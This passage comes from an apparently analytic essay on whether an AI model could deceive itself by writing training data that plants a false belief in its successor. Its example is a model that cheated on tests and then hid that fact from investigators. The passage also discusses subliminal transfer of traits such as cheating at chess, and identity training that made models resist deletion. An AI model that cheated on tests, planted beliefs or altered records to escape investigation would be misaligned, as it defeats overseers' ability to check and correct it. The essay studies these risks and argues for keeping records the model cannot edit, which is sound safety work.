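The training method also matters, though researchers have disagreed about how much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which finetunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They saw no effect when they adjusted all the weights. Feng and colleagues confirmed this for modest amounts of data. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible addition named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully finetuned student 3% of the time.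 But with 500,000 sequences, the fully finetuned student also acquired a strong preference. Repeating a small set of sequences did not have the same effect as adding new ones. So the effect isn't limited to LoRA, though a company could easily see none of it with one set-up and a lot with another.

Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited trait may appear only in a context like the one used in training. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's standard instructions in the context. In one set-up, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. An investigator who changes the instructions might therefore miss an inherited trait.

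It seems unlikely that a plan could pass in this way, which is what matters most for the March case. Most of the traits in these experiments are simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method failed to transmit the idea that AI is superior to humans, an idea that relates two things instead of naming one. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, students learn an instruction subliminally only if its effect on the teacher is close to that of adding one fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity. It is hard to see how such a pattern could record what happened in one session.

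However, more complicated habits can still pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number sequences from this teacher answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts, and never to prompts with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, they altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The student again saw only number sequences, although it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the tokens the teacher chose. It tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In all these experiments the student showed the habit less strongly than its teacher, and Dubiński and colleagues did not work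 out which habits will transfer.

The new version in the March case might therefore inherit a tendency to cheat on tests along with the belief that it has never cheated. It would no longer have the plan, but it would still have some of the character traits that led to it.

### Whether the later version is the same agent

The last two conditions on the list are in tension. The later version must have lost the plan, but the more it has lost, the less reason we have to call it the same agent. If the new version remembered the whole session, it would know about the trick and the dynamic paradox would return. But the old version would have deceived another model if the new one shared nothing with it.

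The same thing could happen to a person. Suppose the official's amnesia drug erased her whole past instead of one evening, and also changed her character and values. The woman who woke up and trusted the diary would be deceived, but it would be odd to call her self-deceived.

The intentionalist can reply that the official is still the same person after she forgets her plan. A year later she still has her childhood memories, her ambitions and her temper. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the view that a person persists through the continuity of her psychological characteristics, provided that the right kind of causal process maintains it. (The main rival view requires continuity of the body or brain.) The connections need not all be direct. An old man may have forgotten his schooldays but remember being thirty, when he could still remember school. So when the official forgets her plan, she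 loses one connection to her earlier self but keeps plenty of others.

*Against Coercion* proposes similar criteria for digital agents, which would need a core of characteristics that changes slowly, if ever, while more superficial ones come and go. A light update seems to meet these criteria, because it adds a claim about March, leaves the model's knowledge and values mostly as they were, and produces the new weights by adjusting the old ones. A replacement trained from scratch would have a much weaker claim to being the same agent, even if the old version had written much of its training data. On this view, the same plan could be self-deception if the company updates the model, but deceiving another model if the company replaces it.

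The reply is weaker for models than for people, because a model has no memories of earlier sessions to connect it with its past, only its knowledge and dispositions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who compares different runs of a model taking up a character in turn to one doctor handing over to another. The second doctor has the clinical notes, but no psychological continuity with the first. The paper answers that two runs of the same model, unlike two doctors, duplicate each other's functioning. It acknowledges that this answer fails when the runs use different models, such as a large and a small one from the same family. An updated model is no longer an exact duplicate of the old one, but it is far closer to it than one doctor is to another.

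An update may also change a model's character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers a conversation in which a model suddenly turns malicious, and asks whether one mind has changed or a second has taken its place. The case of Phineas Gage supports the first description. Gage was a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose personality reportedly changed after an iron bar went through his head, yet everyone still regards him as one man. But Gage also kept his body, and it is doubtful whether anything comparable should count toward a language model's remaining the same mind.

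Hao and Ho list five things that a model's "I" might refer to and give a rule for when each survives. Their rules give conflicting results in the March case.

| What "I" refers to | Rule for survival | Is the new version the planter? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Changing them produces a different individual | No |
| The running process and its context | It ends when the process ends, even if somebody saves the text | No |
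| The model family | It lasts while any member remains | Yes |
| The goal | It lasts while any system pursues it | Only if the goal is the same |
| The preferences | They last while anything has them | Only if the update left them unchanged |

The first two rules make self-deception through training impossible by definition, because training changes the weights and the session always ends. The family rule is too broad, since it also counts a replacement trained from scratch. The goal rule would let even a rival company's model be the planter if it pursued the same objective. The preference rule has a similar fault, but adding the right causal history would fix this and give something close to psychological continuity, which seems the best candidate.

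Asking the model would not settle whether it is the same agent as the planter, because training can change its answer. Before Hao and Ho trained them, models accepted an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of their answers. The figure was 70% after training on 1,200 short dialogues stating that the model is its weights, and 83% after training on a similar set about preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements, yet they also changed what the models chose. Models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them, and much more willing to be shut down if a copy with the same weights would take over. A planter could presumably use such dialogues to make its successor regard itself as the same agent as the planter, or as a different one.

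Continuity also makes the planted belief easier to doubt. If the new version knows it has the old one's preferences, it can reason that it would have planted a reassuring belief about March if given the chance. The official who remembered altering an expense report had the same reason for doubt. A version with very different preferences would have less reason to suspect itself, but it would also be harder to regard as the one that planted the belief. The conflict is milder than the original dilemma because the new version may never think about whether it would have planted the belief.

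So the dilemma does not rule out self-deception through training, but it probably limits it to updates that leave most of the model unchanged. Even then, the model that plants the belief and the model that later holds it are connected more by a shared character than by a shared past. Philosophers who call the official's case self-caused deception would have stronger grounds for calling the model's case that too.

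### Lies, responsibility and records

On the standard definition, someone lies when she says what she believes to be false in order to make somebody else believe it. Some philosophers don't require the intent to deceive, but they still require that the speaker not believe what she says. The new version believes that it passed the tests honestly, so it does not lie to the investigator, just as Sam did not lie to Joan about the weather. A test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs, as the MASK benchmark does, would find no lie. The old version lied when it wrote the documents, which it believed to be false, and an investigator who examines only the new version's honesty would miss those lies.

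Responsibility usually traces back to an earlier choice. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. The official's testimony is sincere, but she is responsible for misleading the investigators because she forged the diary for that purpose. With synthetic document finetuning, the earlier choice is the developer's. If a baker ruins a batch of cakes by following the advice of a model that researchers trained to recommend 450°F, whoever trained and released the model is responsible.

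In the March case, the first candidate for responsibility is a session that has ended. If the new version is the same agent, it inherits whatever responsibility a model can bear. If it isn't, or if models cannot be responsible for anything, the company is the only candidate left. The company bears some responsibility in any case, because it let a model write documents about the model's own conduct and checked them only for style.

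The investigator cannot find out where the belief came from by asking the model, because the model does not remember its training and its account of its origins may itself have been planted. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that researchers instructed to identify as another model. They removed every name for that identity from the teacher's data and trained a Gemma student on the rest. For each of the five identities they tried, the student ranked the assigned identity first. One student, a Gemma model trained on a Qwen model's text, ranked GPT first.

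Evidence about a belief's origin therefore has to come from outside the model. The documents alone may not be enough, because a reader who did not know about March would see nothing odd in them, and would learn even less from a list of numbers. The session is the decisive record because the plan was never written down anywhere else. A company that removes a model's reasoning from the training data should still keep a copy of the reasoning.

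Other records would help to explain traits that nobody deliberately put into the documents. These include the old weights, the prompts, the name of the model that wrote the data, and the training settings. The settings matter because the same data can have a strong effect under some and almost none under others. Tang and colleagues add the teacher's own training data. They planted a preference for bears in their teacher models, putting the relevant statements at either the start or the end of each document. Much less of the preference passed to the students when the statements came at the start, but it was about equally strong in the teachers either way, so testing the teachers would not have revealed the difference.

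The model must not be able to edit any of these records. The official could forge her diary because only she kept it, and a company that lets a model write the only summary of the model's sessions gives the model the same opportunity.
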